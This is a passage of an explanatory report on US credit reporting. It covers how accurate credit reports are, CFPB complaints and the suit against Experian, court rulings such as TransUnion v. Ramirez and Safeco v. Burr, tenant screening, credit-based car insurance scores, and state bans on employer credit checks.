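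The industry takes the same study as evidence that most credit reports are accurate. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a fact sheet among the Utah legislature's papers, puts the share of accurate reports at 97.8 percent. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, explain how such a figure arises. The FTC found that 5 percent of people had an error serious enough to change their risk tier, but each person had about three reports, and only 2.2 percent of the reports contained such an error. PERC, a research group, had put the share of reports with such errors at 0.5 percent in its own 2011 study, which the bureaus' trade association funded. Many of PERC's participants never disputed the errors they thought they had found, and adjusting for that raises its figure to a little over 1 percent.

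Counting errors by report and by person are both legitimate, but they answer different questions. A car lender that orders one report cares how often a report misleads it, and 2 percent is a small cost of business. But about 200 million Americans have credit files, and 5 percent of them is about ten million people. Only about 4 percent of the people invited to each study took part, though the FTC matched its participants to the public by demographics and credit score.

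### The judgments that disappeared in 2017

The credit bureaus have sometimes removed an entire type of record because they could not reliably match it to people. In 2015 they settled with New York's attorney general, and then with 31 other states, over errors and poor handling of disputes. They agreed to stricter standards for civil judgments (court rulings that somebody owes money) and tax liens (government claims on the property of people who owe tax). From July 2017, each record had to include a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and courthouse records had to be checked for updates at least every 90 days.

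Courts had largely stopped putting Social Security numbers in public files to protect privacy. Nearly all civil judgments failed the new test, as did about half of the tax liens, and the bureaus dropped the remaining liens by April 2018. Bankruptcies stayed on credit reports because federal courts identify people better in their records.

The states' accuracy standard in effect limited which data sources credit reports could use. Fair Isaac estimated beforehand that it would raise the scores of about 12 million people, most of them by less than 20 points and around 700,000 by 40 or more. In 2018, CFPB researchers found that it had little effect on scores. People with a judgment against them usually had other bad marks on file, so removing the judgment did not help them much.

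The agreement also covered only the three national bureaus. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another consumer reporting agency, kept selling judgments and liens to lenders in separate reports, and tenant-screening companies still report eviction judgments to landlords.

### Six million complaints

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counted 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019. Credit and other consumer reports accounted for 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, and the most common problem was incorrect information. Some people complained that they had lost jobs and apartments because of errors.

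These figures overstate the number of people with a problem, partly because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission. Credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, also file complaints in bulk, and the CFPB blames social media influencers and AI tools as well for the volume of complaints. The bureaus argue that many complaints are illegitimate, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for spotting such complaints also dismissed genuine ones.

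The credit bureaus seem to fix more when regulators are watching them. In 2021 they reported relief, usually a change to the report, in less than 2 percent of complaints, down from nearly 25 percent earlier, according to the CFPB (2023). The agency criticized them publicly in January 2022, and the rate rose over the next few years. In February 2025 Acting Director Vought ordered the CFPB to stop nearly all of its work. ProPublica calculated that Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to less than 1 percent in 2025, and that TransUnion's had fallen by about half by October. Equifax's rate held up. Just before the change of administration, Equifax had agreed to pay $15 million and fix its dispute process under a binding multiyear order.

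The CFPB replied in June 2026 that the three bureaus together had reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million. It added that companies had been using different definitions of relief. The CFPB's and ProPublica's accounts can both be true, but if ProPublica's rates are right, most of the increase must have come from Equifax.

The CFPB now tells people that they must dispute an error with the bureau before complaining to the agency, and it is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who have not. The bureaus' records may not reliably show who has. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) reports that about 90 percent of complainants say they have already disputed the problem. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian confirmed nearly all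 of them. The agency has also decided to stop publishing people's descriptions of what happened to them, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on January 7, 2025. The agency's new leadership dropped six other credit-reporting cases but kept this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Besides its claims about how Experian coded disputes, the agency alleges that between 2018 and 2021 the company failed to forward more than two million disputes to furnishers within the legal limit of five business days. It also alleges that over one year Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries instead of investigating them, and later restored some of them.

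The CFPB also describes a gap that could affect anyone with an old debt. After a person wins a dispute, the lender deletes the entry but may sell the account to a debt buyer, which reports it again under its own name. Experian's checks stop only the company that first reported the entry from restoring it. The FTC found two cases of reappearing entries, which suggests that this is rare, but it studied a small group of people.

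Much of the court fight so far has been over deadlines. The CFPB and Experian had agreed to pause the deadline for suing during the investigation, but the agreement named Experian Holdings instead of the company the CFPB sued. In October 2025 the judge let the older claims proceed on the theory that both sides had made a mistake (Orrick, *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed*, 2025). Experian denied wrongdoing and asked for a jury trial. The judge struck one of its defenses in January 2026, and the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page lists the exchange of evidence as ongoing.

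### Who can sue after TransUnion v. Ramirez

People can also sue on their own, as Sheppard did. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proof of loss, which makes class actions worthwhile for lawyers. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited who can collect.

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's report flagged him as a possible match for a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert during a seven-month period, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

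The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a person needs a concrete harm to sue in federal court, even if a company has violated a right that Congress created. TransUnion had sent businesses the false alerts about 1,853 people during the period covered by the suit, and the Court considered that harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 people had false alerts in their files but could not show that anyone outside TransUnion had seen them. Justice Kavanaugh compared those alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, dissented, arguing that violating a duty owed to a particular person had always been enough for that person to sue. TransUnion settled for $9 million in 2022.

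If Ana finds the false late payment before any lender orders her report, she may therefore have no federal case, even if the bureau ignores her dispute. Class actions have also become harder, because lawyers must show which members' errors reached a third party. Public Citizen describes a ruling against a class that sued Milliman, which sells medical histories to life insurers. The federal appeals court for the western states required evidence, even before trial, that unnamed members had been harmed.

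In the Experian case, the judge held that a public agency does not have to establish an inaccuracy in the way a private plaintiff must, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025). The CFPB's retreat therefore leaves only the FTC and the states to challenge some violations.

Private suits can still win people compensation when an error has been sent to a third party. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to people whose scores it misreported to lenders during a three-week coding error in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Equifax had miscalculated the scores, so people could not have found the error by checking their credit reports.

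### Tenant reports

Hundreds of companies sell landlords reports on applicants. A typical report combines a credit file with court records of evictions and crimes, and many add a score or a recommendation. These companies are consumer reporting agencies and have the same accuracy duty as Equifax. Mithal told the Senate that in April 2013 the FTC sent warning letters to six websites that shared rental histories with landlords, reminding them of their obligations.

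Eviction records are especially easy to misread. A filing shows only that a landlord asked a court to remove a tenant. The tenant may have paid the next day, or the judge may have dismissed the case, but the record often doesn't include the outcome. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states. On average, 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history.

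The dispute right also works too slowly for renters. Suppose a landlord rejects Ana because her tenant report lists someone else's eviction. She gets an adverse action notice and disputes the record, and the screening company has 30 days to investigate. By then the landlord has rented the apartment. Her next landlord may use a different screening company, which has its own copy of the court record and no record of her dispute. There is no shared file of eviction records that she could correct once for everyone.

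Regulators have brought several cases over background checks, all of which ended in settlements.

| Year | Company | What regulators alleged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | HireRight (job applicants) | Reported other people's criminal records and listed the same offense more than once | $2.6 million |
| 2018 | RealPage | Matched renters to criminal records by last name plus a loose match on first name, middle name or birth date | $3 million |
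| 2020 | AppFolio | Passed on a vendor's criminal and eviction records without adequate checks, including some that were too old to report | $4.25 million |
| 2023 | TransUnion and its rental screening company | Reported sealed eviction cases and counted single cases several times, and did not tell renters which vendors had supplied the records | $15 million |

The largest sum equals about a day and a half of TransUnion's revenue that year.

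### Louis v. SafeRent

The problem for Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, was her tenant-screening score rather than her record. In 2021 she applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, through which a public agency pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. She had a low credit score and some card debt, but also references showing that she had paid rent on time for at least 16 years. SafeRent Solutions, a screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. The management company would not consider an appeal.

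Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in 2022 with a local housing organization. They argued that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. They said this caused a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a legally protected group, because Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to use vouchers and have lower credit scores on average.

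A score that only ranks people by their chance of missing a payment can favor a tenant who costs the landlord more. In a hypothetical case, the rent is $2,000 and a voucher covers $1,460, so the landlord depends on the tenant for only $540. If the voucher holder has a 10 percent chance of missing a month's payment, the landlord loses an average of $54 a month. A tenant without a voucher who has a 5 percent chance would get the better score, but the landlord's average loss would be $100.

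SafeRent responded that landlords make the decisions. In July 2023 the judge allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed, reasoning that a company could be liable for a score it designed and landlords relied on. That same month a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a similar claim against CoreLogic's rental screening business, which later became SafeRent. That product reported whether an applicant had the kinds of criminal record the landlord had chosen to screen for, so the judge considered the landlord responsible for the choice. The two rulings suggest that a company takes on more legal risk when it decides what counts against people.

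SafeRent settled in November 2024 for $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing. About $1.1 million of that went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations on voucher holders unless outside fair-housing experts validate the score for that group. This is more than the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires of any score. But the settlement binds only SafeRent, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

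Screening companies argue that their reports widen access to housing, because a landlord who knows nothing about applicants will demand larger deposits or go by impressions. There is some evidence that landlords do go by impressions. The economists Marina Mileo Gorzig and Deborah Rho sent landlords inquiries under different names before and after Minneapolis restricted the use of criminal, eviction and credit histories in 2020. Discrimination against Black and Somali American men increased there compared with neighboring St. Paul. The result is a reason for caution about banning background checks altogether, but it doesn't show that a credit-based score, which is still unproven as a predictor of good tenancies, should replace a landlord's impressions.

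## Credit history in car insurance prices

Car insurers, unlike landlords, can show that credit history predicts their losses, and nearly all of them in the United States now use it. As a result, a careful driver with unpaid bills can pay far more than an equally careful driver with good credit.

### From credit files to insurance scores

Insurers had long checked credit files for a few items, such as bankruptcies, before selling homeowner's policies. Rona-Tas dates the wider use of credit data in car insurance to the late 1980s. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study that Congress ordered, dates the first modern scores slightly later. Fair Isaac began selling a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995, and the data company ChoicePoint released a competing car score at about the same time.

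The builder of an insurance score uses the same method as for a credit score, and most of the same variables, but fits the weights to what each customer cost the insurer in claims instead of to missed payments. Credit bureaus don't record insurance claims, so the builder also has to match the bureaus' files to insurers' records. Insurers use the score to predict claims costs, not whether customers will pay their premiums.

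Most insurance scores predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. Suppose two equal-sized groups of drivers each pay $1,000 per driver. The insurer pays out $600 per driver for the group with no late payments on file and $900 for the group with some, so the loss ratios are 0.6 and 0.9. The premiums already reflect age, address and driving record, so the gap is roughly what credit history adds to the prediction. To bring both groups to 0.75, the insurer would charge $800 per driver in the first group and $1,200 in the second.

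Competition pushed insurers toward using credit history. In the early 1990s the insurer Progressive used its own methods of predicting risk to find safe drivers whom other companies were overcharging, and offered them lower prices. Its rivals responded by improving their predictions, and many turned to credit scores. The FTC reported that by 2007 the 15 largest car insurers all used them. Rona-Tas put the share of insurers using credit history at over 90 percent in 2017. The newest estimate, which Wu and Nelson cite, comes from Fair Isaac, which sells the scores. It puts the share at about 95 percent of car insurers in the states that allow the practice.

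### What the FTC found

Five insurers with 27 percent of the market gave the FTC data on policies from July 2000 to June 2001, including a ChoicePoint score for the person named first on each policy. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers as on the highest-scoring tenth. After the researchers accounted for age, driving history and the other usual factors, the lowest tenth still cost 1.7 times as much.

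Low scorers had more claims, but their claims were generally no larger, except under comprehensive coverage, which includes theft. Even the lowest-scoring tenth had only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars. The score can therefore separate groups with different average costs but cannot identify which people will crash. Rona-Tas complains that studies of insurance scores tend to report group averages, which makes the correlation look much stronger than it is for individuals. The FTC acknowledged that scores would make prices more accurate on average but less accurate for some people, such as safe drivers with bad credit.

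Consumer and civil rights groups rejected the FTC's study on the day it came out, objecting that the industry had handpicked the data (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring*, 2007). One of them compared this to studying smoking with data chosen by tobacco companies. The five insurers had supplied the same data for an earlier study that their trade associations paid for. But the FTC also built its own score and, using records from an industry-wide claims database, found that it predicted claims for a different set of people. The Texas insurance department had found the same pattern in 2004 with data from six insurers. The evidence that credit history predicts claims is fairly strong. The critics' stronger objection was that nobody could say why it does, and they argued that without a reason, insurers could set prices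 by hair color.

### Prudence, poverty or false claims

Insurers' favorite explanation is prudence, since someone who pays bills on time may also drive carefully and look after a car. Economists and psychologists have found that people who take risks in one part of life often take them in others. One group of researchers has suggested that testosterone and dopamine link bad credit to bad driving. Rona-Tas objects that the only evidence for the insurers' account is the correlation it is supposed to explain. Wu and Nelson point out that during the pandemic many people's finances suffered because they fell ill or worked in a hard-hit industry, regardless of their appetite for risk.

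Rona-Tas finds poverty a more plausible explanation. A driver with savings may pay to fix a scraped door rather than file a claim and see the premium rise, while a driver without savings has to file. On this view, the score predicts claims rather than accidents and is a proxy for income. Herrine considers this the simplest explanation because it fits the finding that low scorers file more claims but not larger ones. Since almost every state requires drivers to have insurance, he says, the extra charge would look a lot like a fee for being poor.

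But poverty probably doesn't fully explain the link between credit scores and claims. The FTC found a strong link for property damage liability, where the other driver usually files the claim. The policyholder's savings should matter less there, although someone with cash could still settle a small dent privately. Low scorers' average claim was also about the same size as other people's, and it should have been smaller if they were filing many extra claims for minor repairs.

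Rona-Tas also suggests that people who don't repay loans may be more likely to invent losses. He cites no direct evidence and suspects that invented losses, too, would go along with low income. Mileage is another possible explanation, since households with low scores may share one car among several drivers. Insurers find mileage hard to measure, which is partly why some now buy driving data.

The FTC could test only one explanation, that people with low scores spend less on maintenance. If so, the score should matter less for new cars, which have had little time to develop faults. Among the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers cost insurers 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth. Among the newest cars, the ratio was 1.68, so maintenance explains a small part of the gap at most. The agency concluded that it had too little evidence to choose among the theories.

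### Race

Six Black and Hispanic customers sued Allstate, saying its scores led to higher prices for minorities. Insurance Journal's 2004 article *It's Not Just the Insurance Industry Using Credit Scores to Size-Up Customers* quotes the company's defense that race is not part of a credit report. But a score can be a proxy for race without including it. Missouri regulators found that the average resident of an all-minority neighborhood scored at about the 18th percentile, compared with about the 57th for the average resident of a neighborhood with no minorities.

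The FTC predicted each customer's claims with and without the credit-based insurance score. Including the score raised the average predicted cost by 10 percent for African Americans and 4.2 percent for Hispanics. It lowered the average by 1.6 percent for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9 percent for Asians. The researchers then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model, so that the score's estimated effect would no longer include differences among those groups. The increases fell only slightly, to 8.9 percent and 3.5 percent. The FTC attributed the difference, 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 points for Hispanics, to the score acting as a proxy for group membership. Scores also predicted claims within each minority group.

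So the score does not work mainly by guessing race. But Black drivers still face an average price increase of about 9 percent when the proxy effect is removed. That increase matters most to them, and the proxy test does not measure it. The consumer groups accused the agency of playing down this result, which was the main thing Congress had asked about. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented, and beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* lists her dissent alongside the report. The researchers tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims well with smaller racial gaps.

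### When an insurer has to tell the customer

In June 2007 the Supreme Court decided in *Safeco v. Burr* when a car insurer owes a new customer an adverse action notice.

According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, GEICO sold car insurance through four companies with different prices, and a customer's credit score helped determine which company made the offer. Ajene Edo got a standard policy instead of a cheaper "preferred" one. GEICO sent him no notice because he would have received the same offer with a neutral score that ignored his credit history. Safeco sent no notices to its customers Charles Burr and Shannon Massey because it believed that a customer's first price could not be an "increase" under the Act.

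The Court held that a first price can count as an increase, but only if the credit report made it higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored credit. It rejected the government's view that anyone who missed the best rate because of credit should get a notice. The Court reasoned that most new customers would then receive one, and the notices would "go the way of junk mail." At renewal, the comparison is with the customer's previous price. Rona-Tas overstates the ruling by describing it as freeing insurers from disclosing the effect of credit at all, since they must still notify anyone whose report makes the first price higher than it would have been without credit.

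Suppose Ana's insurer would charge her $1,000 with a correct file, and $1,500 if it either used the file with the false late payment or ignored her credit. The error costs her $500 a year, but she gets no notice because she pays no more than the neutral price. The Court admitted that its rule would leave some errors undiscovered. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought the problem would be much bigger. An insurer can choose its own neutral score and will probably base it on applicants with no credit history, who tend to be poor risks. If the neutral score is low, most people whose credit costs them money may never get a notice.

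The Court also ruled that people can collect damages for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This did not help Burr and Massey, because the law's wording was unclear enough that Safeco's misreading of it was not reckless.

### Regulators who checked rates but not tiers

GEICO's four companies also illustrate a gap in state regulation. Insurers typically first decide whether to accept a customer and in which tier, often preferred, standard or nonstandard (underwriting), and then calculate the price within that tier (rating). Rona-Tas explains that many states required insurers to file their rates and rating rules for approval, but not their underwriting rules.

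Suppose regulators have approved a premium of $1,000 for the preferred tier and $1,300 for the standard tier, and an insurer accepts people into the preferred tier with a score of 680 or more. If it raises the minimum to 720, people with scores from 680 to 719 pay 30 percent more, even though the approved rates have not changed. Rona-Tas suspects that insurers value scores for reasons besides predicting claims. People with high scores tend to be richer, buy several policies from one company and are less likely to shop around.

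Many states now require insurers to file their scoring models. This lets regulators inspect the formula, but the formula does not show where an insurer draws the line between tiers. Some states also made the models public. The FTC learned that most insurers responded by using different models in those states than elsewhere.

### How lawmakers judged the practice

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the political fight over insurers' use of credit history in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). According to a summary by The Society Pages, she reviewed 28 hours of testimony and thousands of pages of records from debates and investigations in the states, in Congress and among professionals. Insurers relied on what they call actuarial fairness, the idea that it is fair to use any information that predicts claims, while lawmakers wanted to know whether people deserved their prices.

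Kiviat found that lawmakers objected when scores drew distinctions unrelated to ordinary ideas of good and bad behavior. For example, a formula might mark somebody down for opening a new account, which few people consider a fault. Lawmakers also objected when the explanation for a prediction suggested that people were paying for events beyond their control. They responded with exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances," so that a missed payment after the death of a spouse or child would count differently from other missed payments. Kiviat calls this de-commensuration, because it separates cases that a score had put on a single scale.

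Lawmakers who grant these exceptions accept the insurers' basic argument and help only people with a sympathetic story. The Society Pages asks who will be protected if lawmakers consider algorithms unfair only to "good" people. The public seems to share the lawmakers' approach. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* reports a national survey in which Americans drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of personal data that car insurers might use, even after she told them that the data predicted claims.

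### Model laws and bans

In 2002 the National Conference of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, published a model law on insurance scoring. By June 2006, according to the FTC, 27 states had adopted it or something very similar, and only Pennsylvania and Vermont had no rules on the practice. The main state approaches would affect Ana as follows.

| Rule | States in 2006 | What it means for Ana |
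|---|---|---|
| Model law: credit cannot be the only reason to refuse a customer or raise a price | 27 states | Her insurer can charge her more if it also considers something else |
| Limits on using credit against existing customers | Maryland, Oregon | Her current insurer cannot raise her price because of her file, but a new one can charge her more |
| Ban in car insurance | California, Hawaii, Massachusetts | No car insurer can use her file |

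The ban on relying on credit alone restricts very little, because car insurers nearly always consider age, address and driving record too. It does not limit how much weight the score can have. Scores have become almost universal in the states that permit them, despite the spread of the model law. Other parts of the law are more useful. An insurer must tell applicants that it will use their credit information, and it must recalculate the price for a customer whose credit report turns out to be wrong. Ana would know to check her file even if *Safeco* means she gets no federal notice, and a successful dispute would lower her premium.

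Hawaii bans the use of credit history by statute, while California and Massachusetts prevent it through rate regulation. New Jersey once had a ban but had lifted it by the time of the FTC's report.

Under Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, insurers may use only permitted factors to set car insurance prices. The driver's safety record must carry the most weight, followed by the number of miles driven each year and then years of driving experience. The state's insurance commissioner can permit other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, but credit history is not among the permitted factors. Insurers also need approval before they change their rates.

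The difference between the model law and California's rule matters most for new kinds of data. Under the model law, an insurer can adopt a new score as soon as it finds one that predicts claims, and lawmakers have to notice and object to stop its use. In California, the insurer has to persuade the commissioner before using the score. The drawback of California's rule is that insurers cannot use some information that does predict claims.

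### Washington State's attempted ban

The Consumer Federation of America, cited by Wu and Nelson, found in 2021 that good drivers in Washington State paid 35 percent more with fair credit, and 79 percent more with poor credit, than with excellent credit. In 2013 it had found that customers in the lowest credit tier paid 39 percent more than those in the highest at Allstate and 127 percent more at State Farm. A 2016 study found that drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth cost insurers about 65 percent more per policy than those in the highest-scoring tenth. The studies group drivers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the 79 percent gap is not far from the difference in claims, while State Farm's gap is much harder to justify by claims.

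In March 2021 Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule barring insurers from using credit history. He argued that pandemic relief had made credit records unreliable by letting many borrowers postpone payments without harming their credit reports. A judge overturned the rule that October. Kreidler adopted a longer-lasting one in early 2022, and another judge struck it down that August for exceeding his authority. Washington's legislature had already passed a law allowing insurers to use credit history within limits. The CFPB's medical debt rule failed for a similar reason three years later.

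### Who would pay for a ban

Insurers say that bans on credit scoring make careful drivers pay for riskier ones. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, an industry group, said in the PropertyCasualty360 article *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007) that scores reduce "subsidization of bad risks by good ones, meaning most consumers pay less."

The FTC's calculations support him on how many people gain. With scores, 59 percent of customers would pay less, typically by 13 percent, and 41 percent would pay more, typically by 16 percent. Reversing those changes gives a rough estimate of a ban's effect: premiums would typically rise by about 15 percent for the first group and fall by about 14 percent for the second.

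The FTC's estimates are predictions from claims, not prices observed after a ban. The FTC assumed that competition would keep premiums in proportion to risk. It thought its method probably overstated how much scores had changed prices by then, since many insurers did not rescore existing customers. It also had little hard data on the other benefits insurers mention, such as cheaper processing and a greater willingness to cover risky drivers.

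## Credit checks on job applicants and the state bans

Twelve states have restricted employers' use of credit reports since 2007, so economists can compare hiring before and after the bans. For car insurance, they could only predict how a ban on credit history would affect prices. The four main studies seem to disagree about whether the credit check bans worked.

### What employers see

An employer who orders Ana's file usually gets a report without a score. According to OnLabor's *Credit Checks in Employment*, the report shows her name and address, accounts and available credit, payment history, any bankruptcies, and the jobs she has named on credit applications. The national bureaus sell special versions to employers, such as Equifax Persona and TransUnion PEER. Federal law permits these checks if Ana agrees in writing, but she is unlikely to get the job if she refuses.

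The false late payment in Ana's file lowers her score with her lender by 20 points. With an employer, the person reading the report decides how much it matters. Kiviat, who studied the fight over insurance scores, also interviewed 57 hiring managers for *The Art of Deciding with Data* (2019). *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) describes the process those interviews revealed as complex and informal. Managers wanted to prevent theft, avoid lawsuits over negligent hiring, and judge an applicant's honesty and moral character. Most companies let applicants explain bad entries. Even so, a bad report made hiring professionals significantly less likely to recommend an applicant in a survey of more than 1,000 of them by Kiviat and a colleague.

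Estimates of how common the checks are usually come from the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers. In its 2009 survey, 60 percent of respondents said their companies checked the credit of at least some applicants. Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, describe the respondents as managers at Fortune 500 companies, so the figure may not apply to small firms. The association's 2012 report put the share at about 47 percent.

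Both figures include companies that check only some applicants, such as accountants, so the share of applicants checked is far lower than the share of employers that run checks. The think tank Demos surveyed low- and middle-income households with credit card debt. About one in seven respondents remembered an employer asking to check their credit, and about the same share did not know whether one had. One in ten unemployed respondents said they had been told they were turned down for a job because of their credit.

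### Whether credit predicts job performance

Employers have much less evidence to support using credit records than car insurers do. Friedberg and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Andrew Weaver found that the part of a credit record that reflects character did not predict performance, measured by wage growth. In 2012 Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer found little connection between employees' credit histories and their appraisals or dismissals.

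Some evidence supports checking applicants' credit. Corbae and Glover (2024) report in *Employer Credit Checks* that people who are behind on their debts tend to earn less than otherwise similar workers. They infer that patient people both repay their loans and put more effort into becoming productive. But low pay also causes missed payments, so the correlation only weakly supports the practice. Besides being cheap, credit reports may appeal to employers because somebody else keeps them, so applicants can't polish them like a résumé.

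Studies of average performance could also miss rare but expensive events such as embezzlement, and some employers run credit checks only to guard against those events.

### EEOC v. Kaplan

Financial-aid officers at Kaplan Higher Education, a company that runs colleges, had stolen students' payments, and executives had hired their own relatives as vendors, according to Justia's *Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n v. Kaplan Higher Educ. Corp* (2014). Kaplan then began checking the credit of applicants for senior positions and for jobs with access to cash, company accounts or student financial information.

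The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued Kaplan in 2010, arguing that its credit checks had a disparate impact on Black applicants. To prove this, the agency needed each applicant's race, so its expert collected driver's license photographs and had five "race raters" with no special training sort them by race. The underlying data covered 4,670 applicants, according to Midpage's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp* (2014).

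In January 2013, a federal judge threw out the expert's evidence and dismissed the EEOC's case against Kaplan. An appeals court upheld the decision in April 2014. Seyfarth, the law firm that defended Kaplan, quotes the court as calling the expert's method "homemade" and "crafted by a witness with no particular expertise to craft it." The judges also noted that the EEOC ran the same kind of check on its own applicants.

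The courts therefore never decided whether credit checks discriminate, or whether past thefts at Kaplan would have justified them. The agency's failure showed how hard it is to challenge a hiring practice for its disparate impact when employers don't record the race of rejected applicants. State legislatures could restrict credit checks without proving that they had a racially disparate impact.

### The bans and their exemptions

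Lawmakers mostly argued that credit checks trap people who lose a job, because they fall behind on bills and the late payments then make it harder to find another job. Michael Barrett, a Massachusetts state senator, complained that "the overuse of credit reports takes you down when you are down." Rona-Tas describes the same effect in lending, which he calls performativity.

Friedberg and colleagues compiled the dates and exemptions for the first ten states below. New York's are from the law firm Ogletree and the Yonkers Times article *Ban on Use of Credit Checks for Employment Decisions Begins*.

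| State | In force | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | July 2007 | No listed jobs, only a general exception |
| Hawaii | July 2009 | Managers, finance, and a general exception |
| Oregon | March 2010 | Police, airport security, finance, and checks that are "substantially job-related" |
| Illinois | January 2011 | Managers, police, finance, debt collection, government, jobs with confidential data |
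| Connecticut | October 2011 | Managers, finance, jobs with confidential data, and any "bona fide purpose" |
| Maryland | October 2011 | Managers, finance, jobs with confidential data, and checks that are "substantially job-related" |
| California | January 2012 | Managers, police, finance, jobs with confidential data |
| Vermont | July 2012 | Managers, police, finance, jobs with confidential data |
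| Colorado | July 2013 | As in California, plus space and national security |
| Nevada | October 2013 | As in California, plus casinos |
| Delaware | 2014 | All private employers, since the law covers only public ones |
| New York | April 2026 | Police, security clearances, access to trade secrets, authority over agreements of $10,000 or more |

Law firms often leave out Delaware and call New York the eleventh state with a ban, as Bleakley Platt & Schmidt's *New York Becomes 11th State to Ban Most Credit Checks by Employers* does. Several cities have their own bans. New York City's dates from 2015, and Paul Hastings' *New York State Bans Use of Consumer Credit History for Employment Purposes* says the state law copies it almost word for word. Bills for a national ban have not passed. The version from Senators Sanders and Warren would have exempted only checks required by law and jobs that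 need a security clearance.

The exemptions cover many workers. In Maryland, 41 percent of the unemployment spells that Friedberg and colleagues studied followed a job that the ban did not cover, compared with 13 percent in Nevada. Most of the exempted jobs involve money or secrets, where an employer's fear of theft is most plausible.

New York's law defines credit history so that an employer also may not get around the ban by asking an applicant about her debts. Seyfarth's *New York State Bans the Use of Credit Checks* (2026) reports that the law also bars background-screening agencies from supplying credit history unless an exemption applies.

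Many checks continue even with a ban. Using Equifax's counts of employer inquiries for 2009 to 2014, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag estimate in the manuscript of *No more credit score* (2020) that bans reduced checks per unemployed person or per new hire by only 7 to 11 percent. They found this surprisingly small. They note that the counts are noisy and come from one bureau, and that exempt employers could carry on as before. Some employers may also have ignored the law.

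### Job seekers with bad credit

Friedberg and colleagues tried to identify the people the bans were meant to help. They used a government survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded, week by week, whether each person had a job. The survey has no credit reports, so they counted people as financially distressed if their household reported failing to meet its essential expenses at some point in the past year. Answers to a similar question in another survey suggest that this is a fairly good stand-in for poor credit. In that survey, 57 percent of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills had credit scores of 620 or less, compared with 19 percent of everyone else.

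They compared how quickly people found work before and after each ban, using states without a ban to account for changes in the wider economy. Their sample had 10,249 spells of unemployment, 2,888 of them among distressed people. After a ban, distressed people found jobs at a 28 percent higher rate, which works out to about seven weeks less unemployment and $3,700 in extra earnings. Before the bans, 21.5 percent of distressed job seekers in these states found work within three months, compared with 27.2 percent of others. The bans closed nearly all of that gap.

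Two checks make it more likely that the bans caused this. Distressed people whose last job was in a line of work exempt from the bans saw no benefit. The researchers also assigned the ten bans to randomly chosen states 1,000 times, and the real bans produced a stronger result than 96.7 percent of these random assignments. This is good evidence, but weaker than the ordinary significance test suggests, because only ten states had bans.

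Under a ban, the distressed people who were hired also became about 13 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily in the first year. If credit reports had been screening out bad workers, that chance should have risen. But most of these losses were layoffs or temporary jobs ending, so the drop may mean that people got steadier jobs, and it is weak evidence of how well they worked.

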